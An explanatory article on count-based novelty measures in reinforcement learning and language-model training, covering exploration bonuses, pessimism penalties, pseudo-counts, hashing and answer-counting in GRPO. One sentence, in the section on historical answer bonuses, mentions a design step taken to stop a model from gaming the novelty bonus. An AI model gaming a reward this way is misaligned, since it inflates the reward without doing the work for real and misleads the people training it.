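# Count-based novelty measures and out-of-distribution risk

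## What is count-based novelty, and why can a rare state be both an opportunity and a risk?

Count-based novelty is a measure of how new something is, based on how rarely it has occurred. A learning system counts the situations it has met, or the actions it has tried, and gives higher scores to those with lower counts. Researchers developed these scores for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. They have since adapted novelty rewards to the training of large language models, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes.

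The scores can be used to encourage or discourage low-count choices. A system that can keep experimenting gets extra reward for these choices because it learns by trying them. If a system must instead decide from a fixed set of records, it rates them lower because its estimate of their value may be badly wrong. Both uses rest on the same piece of statistics.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

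*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses the standard setting, in which an agent (the learning system) is always in one of a finite set of states, such as positions in a board game. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. It doesn't know these probabilities or the average rewards in advance. A policy is any rule for choosing actions.

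The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent never observes values directly, so it forms a value estimate from the rewards and moves it has seen so far, and this estimate can be wrong.

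In language-model training, each sampled attempt at a problem is a rollout, and several attempts at the same problem form a group. A verifier independently checks whether a rollout is correct, for example by comparing it with a known answer or running tests that a program must pass. Where no such check exists, developers often estimate the score with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how a judge would rate the output. *ExTra* (2026) notes that GRPO, a common training method, normalises rewards within the group instead of using a separate network to estimate value. A rollout therefore gains credit by scoring higher than the other attempts at the same problem.

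Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has a pass@1 of 0.1 and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of about 0.65. A correct answer that the model rarely produces can therefore still raise its pass@k score considerably. Such answers are also hard to find, because exploration in language models comes mainly from random sampling of the next word fragment. The model has to produce a rare, coherent, many-step attempt by chance before it has anything to learn from.

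### What a count measures

For counting, a state can be anything that recurs, such as a situation, a situation together with an action, a final answer or a solution strategy. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) write N for the number of times a state occurs in a sequence of length n, and N/n for its relative frequency. The sequence serves as the reference collection for counting, and may be the agent's whole training history, a fixed dataset or a single batch. A state is rare when N/n is small, and count-based novelty is any score that rises as N falls.

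The usual novelty score is 1/√N, where N is the number of times a state has been visited. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, used it to reward simulated robots for exploring buildings. They divided each floor into square cells 0.3 or 0.5 metres wide, treated each cell as a state, and made the reward for being in a cell proportional to its score. The reward at four visits is therefore half the reward at one visit, and at a hundred visits it is a tenth. This method only works when states repeat. Camera images and paragraphs of text almost never do, so for such cases Bellemare and colleagues derive pseudo-counts, which are effective counts computed from a probability model.

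The square root comes from how errors average out. Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its true mean is 0.5, so every trial misses the mean by 0.5. Each new miss is as likely to offset the running total of misses as to add to it, so the typical size of that total grows only with the square root of the number of trials. After a hundred trials it is about 5, compared with 50 if every miss were in the same direction. Dividing by the hundred trials gives a typical error of 0.05 in the average. More generally, if single trials have standard deviation σ, the average of N independent trials is off by about σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many trials.

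Strehl and Littman give an explicit margin of error for estimated rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the average observed over N trials, with probability at least 1−δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.14 after 100 trials and 1.36 after one. A margin of 1.36 is larger than the whole range of possible rewards, so after one trial the bound rules out no possible mean.

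The uncertainty that shrinks here is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. More data doesn't reduce the randomness in the rewards themselves. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we can be confident that it lands heads half the time, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as the first.

A state with a low count doesn't necessarily have a low frequency. A state that occurs 100 times in a million observations is very rare, but its average reward is known fairly well because the estimate rests on 100 trials. A state that occurs once in ten observations is a thousand times as frequent, but its average reward is hardly known at all. The error in the estimate depends on the state's count, N, whatever the total number of observations, n.

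An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the model's estimates may not hold there. A state with a low count is not necessarily OOD. If a robot has never entered a stretch of corridor, that cell has a count of zero, but the corridor may look exactly like dozens the robot has already crossed, and its vision model would have no trouble there. Conversely, a state with a high count in one dataset may be OOD for a model trained on another.

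### From margins of error to an exploration bonus

The exploration bonus grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to earn as much as possible over many plays. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far can abandon the best machine for good after an unlucky start. Spreading plays evenly forever wastes money on machines already known to be bad.

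Lai and Robbins proposed an answer in 1985, which was to rank machines by an upper confidence bound: the highest mean payout that the data still make plausible. Their index was hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a much simpler version, derived from work by Agrawal in 1995, under the name UCB1. After one play of each machine, the gambler at time t always chooses the machine with the largest value of

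observed mean + √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times that machine has been played. The second term is the exploration bonus. A machine can come top because it really pays well or because it has a wide margin of error, and either reason justifies a play. If it pays well, the gambler earns. If it doesn't, N goes up, the margin narrows and the machine drops down the ranking. The slowly growing ln t brings neglected machines back for an occasional recheck.

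Auer and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the expected number of plays of an inferior machine stays below 8 ln n/Δ² plus a small constant, where n is the total number of plays and Δ is the gap between that machine's true mean reward and the best machine's. For two machines that pay off 90% and 60% of the time, one of the easy cases in their experiments, the bound is roughly 1,000 plays of the worse machine out of 100,000.

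In the experiments, the simplest rival to UCB1 almost always did best once the experimenters had tuned it to the problem. This rival plays the machine that currently looks best, except that it sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks steadily. Its performance deteriorated fast when it was badly tuned. A modified UCB1, for which the experimenters had no proof, came close to the well-tuned rival in most cases. On this evidence, the advantage of counting is that it needs less prior knowledge of the problem.

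The rule is still commonly used. *Ballad* (2026) uses it to choose among language models during an automated search for better algorithms. A model called N times gets a bonus of β√(log T / N), where T is the full budget of calls. Without the bonus, the search would mostly call whichever model produced a high early score, and a stronger model might never get enough calls for its quality to show.

Slot machines have no consequences beyond the payout. In most reinforcement-learning problems an action also moves the agent somewhere, and a little-explored state may lie many steps away. Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) handles this by placing the bonus inside the value estimate itself. For a state s and an action a, it solves

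Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a).

R̂ is the average reward observed so far for that action in that state. T̂(s′|s,a) is the observed share of cases in which the action led to state s′, so the sum is the average estimated value of the next state, assuming the agent then takes the action a′ that looks best. The last term, β·N^(−1/2), is the bonus, and the constant β sets its weight. Because Q appears on both sides of the equation, a bonus in one state raises the estimated value of every step that leads there. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 1 that the agent can reach with certainty in three steps adds about 0.73 to the estimated value of the first step. This lets the agent plan a route to a room it has hardly visited.

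If β is high enough, Q overestimates the true optimal value with high probability, and Strehl and Littman prove that the agent then acts within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on that number grows as S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) for S states and A actions. For a toy problem with 100 states, 4 actions, γ of 0.9 and ε of 0.1, this expression equals 40 trillion. The bound is useful because it rules out exponential growth in the worst case, but it doesn't predict training time. Strehl and Littman call it the best bound they could prove and expect that it may be possible to improve it.

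### The same count with either sign

Suppose a learner must choose between two options. Option A has an average reward of 0.6 over 100 trials, and option B has an average reward of 1.0 from a single trial. With β = 1, the novelty term is 1/√N.

| Option | Observed mean | N | 1/√N | Mean plus term | Mean minus term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

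Adding the term ranks B well above A, while subtracting it ranks A first. Both columns use the same data and counts, so the reversal comes only from the sign. Adding the term ranks B first for any value of the weight β, but subtracting it ranks A first only when β exceeds about 0.44.

Both choices are reasonable given what each learner can do next. If B's first result was luck and every later trial gives a reward of 0, a learner that adds the bonus will try B four more times. By then B's score has fallen to 0.65, below A's 0.7, so the learner returns to A. It gives up a reward of about 0.6 on each of those four trials but learns more about B. A learner confined to old records can't test B and then switch back, so if it picks B, it has to stay with B.

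That is why methods for offline learning, which works only from a fixed dataset, subtract a pessimism penalty of the same form. The penalty guards against choosing a poor option because its few records happen to look good. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case with two options whose true means are 1 and 0, where all but one of the records are for the better option. Choosing the option with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in expectation. More records on the better option can't bring that loss to zero, because the single record on the worse one will sometimes be misleadingly high.

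Caution can also reduce reward. If B really gives a reward of 1.0 every time, the pessimistic learner gets about 0.4 less on each decision than it would by choosing B. It would switch after five records of B at that level, but it cannot collect them.

The term 1/√N measures only how far off the estimate of B's value might be, so it is the same whether B is valuable or worthless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues encountered this limitation in practice. In large buildings, the count-based reward led to better exploration than the three alternatives they tested, but in small cluttered rooms it came third of the four. They attribute this to the way it rewards every location equally, including those from which there is little to see.

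However, the process that produces the counts usually favors some options over others. If a competent person made the choices, a low count is some evidence that the option is poor. Chen and colleagues observe that subtracting the penalty works well in their two-option case partly because the method in effect follows the preferences in the dataset. The same reasoning applies to answers sampled from a trained language model. If fifteen of sixteen rollouts agree on an answer, the one that differs may have avoided an error that the others share, or it may just contain a mistake.

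Some current training methods favor such cases, while others penalize them. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists one method that gives extra weight to low-probability attempts that turn out correct, and another that assigns negative rewards to confident answers that depart from the majority. The dispute is over whether a low count is evidence that the rare case is good or bad, or only a measure of how little anyone has examined it.

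## Rare compared with what: a batch, a training history or a dataset?

Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and answers 42 once. In that batch, 42 has a count of 1 and looks rare. If the model has trained on the problem for a long time, 42 may already have come up 400 times, which makes it one of the most familiar answers in the training history. A fixed dataset of worked solutions might not contain 42 at all. If N is the number of times the answer appears, the score 1/√N is 1 for the batch and 0.05 for the training history. It has no finite value for the dataset, where N is 0.

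We therefore can't interpret a novelty score without knowing its reference collection. We also need to know what counts as the same state, because two attempts that both reach the answer 42 may have no lines of working in common.

### Histories fill up, batches start afresh

Researchers working on games and simulated worlds faced this choice before those working on language models. A global bonus uses counts from the whole of training, while an episodic bonus uses counts from only the current episode (one run from start to finish). *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both during training on four tasks from MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. The global bonus shrank a great deal because less and less was new to the agent. The episodic bonus did not shrink in this way and was the larger of the two for most of training. That would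 explain why adding the two together gave little benefit over the episodic bonus alone.

The choice doesn't always matter much. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tested an episodic bonus and a global bonus on agents with several types of memory. With one common type of memory, the chance that a run with the episodic bonus beat a run without it was 0.95, 1.00, 0.47 and 0.37 on four tasks. The figures for the global bonus were 0.97, 1.00, 0.56 and 0.35. The results depended far more on whether the task needed exploration than on the period over which the agent counted.

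### Counting answers over a history or within a group

The two collections differ more in language-model training. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on mathematics problems with a verifier for the final answer. They counted final answers, treating mathematically equal ones as the same. This kept the counting manageable because the models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many attempts.

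Song and colleagues wanted to counter a side effect of ordinary training with GRPO, which made the models' answers less varied even on questions they had never solved. They conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Unsolved questions should not cause it themselves, because the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. By the end of training, the models had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of attempts.

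Their historical bonus is the smaller of 1 and 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question since training began. To stop the model from gaming the bonus, they left the answer out of the update, so training changed only the reasoning that led to it.

With this bonus the models consistently solved more training questions, but their test results did not consistently improve. At the end of training on the easier of two problem sets, Llama's pass@1 was 0.233 with the bonus and 0.215 without it, while Qwen's was 0.372 with it and 0.381 without. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes the model return to wrong answers too often. A verifier gives the same verdict on an answer every time, unlike a slot machine, so one failure is enough to establish the answer's value. Yet after four failures that answer still earns half the maximum bonus.

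They fixed this by subtracting a baseline, so that familiar answers lose reward. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other attempts in the group, and another subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains reward only if its count is below four. With a constant of 1, which they used for the easier problem set, the bonus is never positive and only penalizes repetition.

Song and colleagues report that both versions improved test performance across models and datasets. One exception was Llama on the harder set, where the best pass@32 was lower with the constant baseline (0.448) than with ordinary training (0.474). It is also unclear why a constant baseline should help, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. Some of the gain may come from the repaired versions switching the bonus off whenever every attempt in a group is correct.

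The batch method does not use the training history. Each attempt's penalty is the number of other attempts in its group that gave the same answer, divided by the group size. If five of eight attempts agree, each of the five loses 4/8. If two others share a different answer, each loses 1/8. An attempt with a unique answer loses nothing.

| | Ordinary training | Historical, constant baseline | Batch penalty |
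|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers in 8 attempts, unsolved questions | 4.81 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| Distinct answers in 8 attempts, solved questions | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Final pass@1, Llama, easier set | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| Final pass@1, Qwen, harder set | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| Final pass@32, Llama, easier set | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Final pass@32, Qwen, harder set | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.594 |

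The historical method found more distinct answers over the course of training, but each group of eight was hardly more varied than under ordinary training. The difference of 0.05 is smaller than the variation between runs. The batch penalty solved fewer training questions than the historical method and found fewer distinct answers in total, but its groups were more varied, and all of the extra variety was on unsolved questions. In all four pairings of model and problem set, the batch penalty finished with a higher pass@32 than the constant-baseline version. These are averages over two or three runs, and the smaller gaps, such as 0.589 against 0.594, could easily be due to chance.

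Each method can also fail completely in principle. Suppose a model has given answers A and B a hundred times each and answer C four times. It can receive a high historical bonus by giving C for all eight answers in a group, even though the group then has no variety. The batch penalty fails when a model gives the same eight distinct wrong answers in every round. No answer repeats within a round, so the model avoids the penalty without ever finding anything new. Song and colleagues present these as constructed examples. In their experiments, the two methods seemed to support each other, since a wider search over training leaves more answers for each group to draw on.

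They also tried the batch method with its sign reversed, giving a bonus of 1 to any answer that was unique in its group. This made no meaningful difference in training or testing. They don't explain why, but the bonus makes fewer distinctions than the penalty. In a group split five, two and one, the penalty is different for each of the three answers, while the bonus treats the answer that appeared twice the same as the one that appeared five times. The bonus therefore gives the model no incentive to spread its attempts more evenly among its common answers.

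*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for models that look up documents before answering. A rollout earned a small bonus if no other rollout in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The model trained without the bonus improved more. The comparison is imperfect because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run at 700 of 1,000 steps. There may also have been little left to gain, since the untrained model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of search queries per problem.

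### One occurrence in eight

Small groups also measure rarity badly. If an answer has probability p on each attempt, it appears exactly once in n independent attempts with probability

n · p · (1−p)^(n−1).

An answer that the model gives with probability p = 0.3 appears exactly once, and so looks unique, in about 20% of groups of n = 8 answers. An answer with p = 0.01 appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The other 92% of groups contain no sign that it exists.

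A single occurrence could therefore come from either kind of answer, and we can't tell which from the group alone. If the model has only one or two 1% answers, a unique answer is more likely to be the 30% answer. If it has thirty of them, each group will contain on average about 2.2 unique answers that are 1% answers, compared with 0.2 from the 30% answer, so most unique answers will be rare. Eight attempts are too few to show how many rare answers the model has.

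Larger groups help, but slowly. With 16 attempts, the 30% answer looks unique only about 2% of the time. However, we need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% answer at least once.

This limits what any reward computed within a group can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) adds that rare solutions have little influence on training even when we average over all the groups in which they might appear. If B is the largest credit or blame that one attempt can receive, the expected size of the direct update to a solution with probability p is at most 2Bp(1−p). The limit is 0.42B for a 30% solution and about 0.02B for a 1% solution. A solution that becomes rare is therefore hard to reinforce as well as hard to find again. The paper's remedy is replay, which reuses old solutions in training so that the model doesn't have to rediscover them.

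Counting over the training history removes most of the sampling noise. After a hundred rounds of eight attempts, an answer the model gives 1% of the time should have a count near 8 and one it gives 30% of the time a count near 240, so they are easy to tell apart. But this assumes that the model stays the same, and training changes it. Because the history pools answers from past versions of the model, an answer that was common early on keeps its high count even if the current model almost never gives it. A batch gives a noisier estimate, but it samples only the current model.

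A fixed collection avoids both problems if it is large enough. To test whether training preserves rare correct solutions, *F-GRPO* (2026) samples 800 attempts at each of 256 problems from the model before training. It keeps the correct attempts and labels as rare the 1% with the lowest length-adjusted probability under that original model, which gives 1,263 solutions. Researchers can then check how much probability each trained model still gives to the same solutions.

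In a related test, the paper's proposed method gave the five least likely correct solutions more total probability than GRPO did on 89 of 97 problems. "Rare" here means rare for the original model, so a solution can still count as rare after training has made it common, while a new solution that the original model never produced cannot be counted.

### Deciding what counts as the same state

Counting whole states is of little use if the learner never has a reason to visit a state twice. This is the case in classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting point to a goal, and the effects of every action are known. In *Count-based Novelty Exploration in Classical Planning*, Rosa and Lipovetzky (2024) instead count how many earlier states each fact was true in. A state's score is the lowest count among the facts that are true in it, and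 the planner examines states with low scores first. Suppose a delivery robot is in the warehouse, the door is open and the parcel is on the truck. If these facts were true in 5,000, 1,200 and 3 earlier states respectively, the state's score is 3.

Older planners recorded only whether a fact, or a pair of facts, had appeared before. Once every pair has appeared, no state is new, and the planner has to move on to larger combinations. This soon becomes impractical, because 100 facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Counts still distinguish states after every fact and pair has appeared.

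On 1,831 benchmark problems, a planner that counted single facts solved 1,568 on average, against 1,555 for a version that recorded first appearances of facts and pairs of facts. The overall gain is small, but in Ricochet Robots, a puzzle about sliding robots, counting solved 19 of 20 problems and the older method solved one. Counting did worse on various other kinds of problem. A planner that alternated between the two methods solved 1,600, so each evidently solves some problems that the other misses.

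These planners also narrow the reference collection by counting a fact only among earlier states that match the current one in certain respects, such as the number of unmet goals. A parcel being on the truck may be common early in the search but new once only one goal remains.

A state can contain a rare fact and still closely resemble earlier states. Rosa and Lipovetzky measure how different a state is by the share of its facts that differ from those of an earlier state, averaged over all earlier states. They prove that this average is at most 1 minus the relative frequency of the state's rarest fact. If even the rarest fact held in 90% of earlier states, the new state differs from them by at most 10% on average. If the rarest fact has never occurred, the limit is 100%, so the state could differ by any amount. For example, a state with one new fact and 99 that match every earlier state gets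 the best possible novelty score but differs from earlier states by only 1%.

For language models, the choice of unit determines which differences count. If we count final answers, an algebraic proof and a geometric proof of the same result are one state, whereas if we count exact texts, even two wordings of the same proof are different states. Counting strategies falls between these extremes, but it requires a judge, often another language model, to decide which solutions use the same strategy.

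Song and colleagues show when counting answers helps. They model reasoning as a bandit with K possible chains of reasoning but only m possible answers, where m is much smaller than K. If the learner can't use one chain to learn about others with the same answer, the small number of answers doesn't help, and the worst-case loss can still grow with K. If seeing an answer once reveals every chain that leads to it, the loss over T attempts grows no faster than √(mT log T), which doesn't depend on K. They call the second assumption idealised, and a real model presumably falls somewhere between the two.

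### Three measures of the same experiments

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the novelty of the same set of choices in three ways. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose experiments from seven datasets whose results were already known. For one dataset, the model had to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction by choosing one each from 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. It could test 50 of the 1,728 combinations, five at a time, and saw the results after each round.

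Akke and colleagues define the measures as follows:

- Novelty is the distance to the nearest past trial: the smallest number of components in which the proposed experiment differs from any earlier one, divided by the total number of components.
- Rarity depends on how seldom each component's chosen option appears in past trials. They estimate its frequency as (count + 1)/(trials + number of options), so after 40 trials an untried ligand gets 1/52 instead of zero. They then average the result across components on a logarithmic scale.
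- Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all available options that the model has tried at least once.

Distance, rarity and coverage can rank the same proposals differently. Suppose one proposal copies an earlier trial but replaces the ligand with one that the model has never used. Its distance is only 1/5, but it contains a very rare option and adds 1/26 to coverage. Another proposal combines five familiar options but differs from every earlier trial in at least three components. Its distance is 3/5, but its rarity is low and it adds nothing to coverage.

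All three measures tend to change as trials accumulate, whatever the model does, so Akke and colleagues report each one relative to a random choice from the remaining experiments. The language models scored below random on all three, by roughly 0.3 on distance. Scoring below random isn't a fault in itself, since random choices make no attempt to find good results. A standard statistical method that adds an uncertainty bonus also scored about 0.15 below random, but the language models stayed much closer to past trials.

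They did so even though 92% of their reasoning traces mentioned exploration. Akke and colleagues used another language model to rate how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, then compared the ratings with the choices. The correlation was about zero for distance and rarity, and weakly positive for coverage gain. Whether the models seem to explore more when they say they will therefore depends on the measure used.

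Explicitly telling the models to consider the whole search space did not significantly change any of the three measures. Removing the list of past trials from the prompt had more effect, raising their distance and rarity scores by about 0.05, though both remained below random. In this test, the models could still use a statistical tool that learned from the results. The more novel choices did not clearly improve or worsen overall performance.

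In one case from the same study, a fixed dataset and a history of trials give opposite measures of rarity. The best ligand for the reaction, CgMe-PPh, never appears in RedPajama or C4, two public collections of text for training language models. A better-known rival, X-Phos, appears 435 times. When GPT-5.4 could see the real names, it chose CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its selections and X-Phos in 63.3%. When the researchers disguised the task with unrelated words, it chose CgMe-PPh in 48.5% and X-Phos in 12.3%.

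The public collections are only a proxy for the text OpenAI used, and three of the five models did not significantly avoid the unfamiliar ligand, so a low count in the literature isn't enough to predict what a model will do. But the effect of an exploration bonus depends heavily on which collection supplies the counts. A bonus based on the two text collections would have favoured CgMe-PPh, while one based on GPT-5.4's own trials in the disguised task would have steered the model towards almost any other ligand.

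## What can be counted when no state ever repeats?

An agent playing an Atari video game sees screens of 160 by 210 pixels, and each pixel can take 128 values. Under an exact count, changing one pixel makes the screen a new state. A robot's joint angles and pages of mathematical reasoning also almost never repeat exactly. However long an agent trains, nearly every state it could encounter has a count of zero.

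When states almost never repeat, the 1/√N bonus is useless as a guide because almost every screen the agent meets is new and earns the same bonus. Sasikumar (2017) adds in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* that an unvisited state looks completely unknown even if it closely resembles one the agent visits often. A useful substitute has to let a visit to one state count partly towards similar states.

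### Pseudo-counts from a probability model

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which gives every possible state a probability and updates these probabilities after each observation. A screen that has never appeared can still get a fairly high probability if its parts are familiar.

Let ρ be the probability of a state before the agent observes it, and ρ′ the probability of the same state after the model has learned from that one observation. If the model simply counted, both would be relative frequencies:

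ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

N̂ is the pseudo-count and n̂ is the matching total. We know ρ and ρ′ from the model, so we have two equations for two unknowns. The first gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second and multiplying out gives ρ′N̂/ρ + ρ′ = N̂ + 1, and collecting the terms in N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a state has occurred 4 times in 100 observations and the model simply counts. Then ρ is 4/100, or 0.0400, and ρ′ is 5/101, or about 0.0495. The numerator is 0.0400 × 0.9505 = 0.0380 and the denominator is 0.0095, so the formula gives back 4.

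Models that assign a state the same starting probability can give it different pseudo-counts. If one more observation raises the probability from 0.0400 to 0.0401, the pseudo-count is 384, but if it raises the probability to 0.2, the pseudo-count is 0.2. A state therefore counts as familiar when seeing it again barely changes the model. This dependence on how much the model changes also links pseudo-counts to information gain.

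Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk upwards for 250,000, and then do both again. They tracked the pseudo-counts of two events, standing at the start and reaching the far side. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the model has to generalise across different images of the same event.

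The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the start position. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken made no crossings, because much of the image is the same in both events.

The size of the pseudo-counts was less accurate. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures, and the ratio between the two pseudo-counts was also wrong. A smaller bonus weight β would correct pseudo-counts that were all too low by the same factor, but no choice of β can correct a wrong ratio.

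These errors depend on how fast the model learns. If a model moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation, and α = 1/n after n observations, its pseudo-counts equal the real counts. Bellemare and colleagues also consider α = n^(−2/3), which shrinks more slowly. The probabilities still settle on the right values, but each observation moves them too far, which makes the pseudo-counts too low. At this rate, a state that makes up 1% of a million observations has a pseudo-count of about 100 instead of 10,000.

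The formula works only if observing a state raises the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability stays the same, the pseudo-count is infinite, and if it falls, the pseudo-count is negative. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists two further restrictions. The model must output proper probabilities that sum to one, which rules out many powerful models, and it must update exactly once per visit, which rules out the usual practice of training on batches.

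### Counting cells instead of states

Hashing avoids the density model by sorting states into cells and counting visits to each cell. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, use a method called SimHash, which works as follows:

1. Write the state as a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel.
2. Multiply the list by a table of k × D random numbers, drawn once at the start. This gives k numbers.
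3. Keep only the sign of each, which leaves a code of k bits.
4. Add one to the count n for that code, and pay the agent a bonus of β/√n.

Each bit records which side of a random plane the state lies on, so two states in nearly the same direction from the origin usually get the same bit. If they are 9 degrees apart, each bit matches with probability 0.95. All the bits must match for the states to share a cell, which happens 44% of the time with 16 bits but only about 4% of the time with 64. Using too few bits merges states that the agent should tell apart, and using too many brings back the original problem of counts that never rise.

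Changing the number of bits doesn't help if the list of numbers in step 1 is poor. Pixel values can be a poor list because how similar two screens look doesn't reliably indicate whether they call for the same action. Tang and colleagues therefore also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of values between 0 and 1 and then reconstructs the image from them. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 gives a code, which SimHash then shortens.

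This approach needed several fixes. The network could store the difference between two images as 0.6 versus 0.7, reconstruct both perfectly, and still give them the same code, because both values round to 1. Adding random noise to the values during training forces the network to push them further apart. Values the network didn't use could hover around 0.5 and flip between 0 and 1 when rounded, so Tang and colleagues added a training term that pushes every value towards 0 or 1.

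The codes can also drift. The autoencoder keeps learning, so the same image may later get a different code and lose its old count. Slower training and shorter codes reduce this problem.

Tang and colleagues also tested a hand-designed summary of the screen, which did best of their three versions on three of six Atari games. The autoencoder did best on the other three. Raw pixels came first on none, which supports their view that a good code must keep the information that matters for the task. All three versions ignored motion, because the counter used only the latest frame, while the agent's policy also used the previous four. An enemy moving left and one moving right could therefore be counted as the same state.

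### Novelty in the wrong features

Sasikumar illustrates the risk with a diner called Alice, who wants to try new restaurants and cares about cuisine. Her novelty measure, however, treats restaurants as similar if they are close together. It therefore recommends a Chinese restaurant in a distant suburb, although she has already eaten at many Chinese restaurants.

A similar failure occurred in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops across a pyramid of cubes. Sasikumar describes a 2015 exploration method by Stadie, Levine and Abbeel that scored below an agent exploring at random. When the player reaches the second level, the colours change dramatically but the task stays the same. The method was sensitive to colour, so it gave high bonuses to every state on the new level, although the agent already knew how to play there.

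In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin et al. (2017) suggest measuring novelty with the same features the agent uses to estimate value. If cuisine predicts how much Alice enjoys a meal, it should also determine which restaurants count as new.

Their density model gives each feature its own probability and multiplies these together. A feature value that has occurred N times in t observations gets probability (N + ½)/(t + 1), so a value that has never occurred still gets a little. In their example, states have three features, each 0 or 1, and the agent has seen the state (0,1,0) three times. The model gives (1,1,0), which differs in one feature, a probability of ⅛ × ⅞ × ⅞, or about 0.1. It gives (1,0,1), which differs in all three, a probability of about 0.002. Putting these probabilities through the pseudo-count formula gives the following results:

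| State | Times seen | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count | Bonus 1/√N̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 3 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 3.07 | 0.57 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 | 1.43 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 3.63 |

The familiar state gets almost exactly its true count. The two unseen states get different bonuses, though exact counting would give them the same one. Martin and colleagues also prove that, with plain relative frequencies, a state's probability can't exceed the average share of features it has in common with past states, so a state that shares few features with them must get a low probability.

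The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because the model multiplies the features' separate probabilities and ignores how features combine. Suppose an agent has seen (1,1) fifty times and (0,0) fifty times. Each feature is 1 in half of these observations, so the model gives (1,0) a probability of 0.25, the same as (1,1). Both get a pseudo-count of about 37, although the agent has never seen (1,0). The method can therefore miss a state that is new only because it combines ordinary features in an unusual way.

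A feature set built to predict value can also contain many features that don't help in a particular game. In Freeway, with the bonus weight that suited the other games, the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new patterns of traffic. Martin and colleagues take this as support for measuring novelty in task-relevant features. But the traffic features came from the same set that the agent used to estimate value, so the case also counts against their proposal.

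### Recovering a count from coin flips

Lobel and colleagues get a count from random signs, without a density model. Each time a state occurs, they toss a fair coin and record +1 or −1, then average the results for that state.

The average tends to shrink towards zero as tosses accumulate, and its expected square depends only on the number of tosses, N. If the signs are c₁ to c_N, the square of their average is (c₁ + … + c_N)²/N². Multiplying out the bracket gives N squares such as c₁², each equal to 1, and cross terms such as c₁c₂. Each cross term is as likely to be +1 as −1, so it averages to zero. The expected square of the average is therefore N/N², or 1/N.

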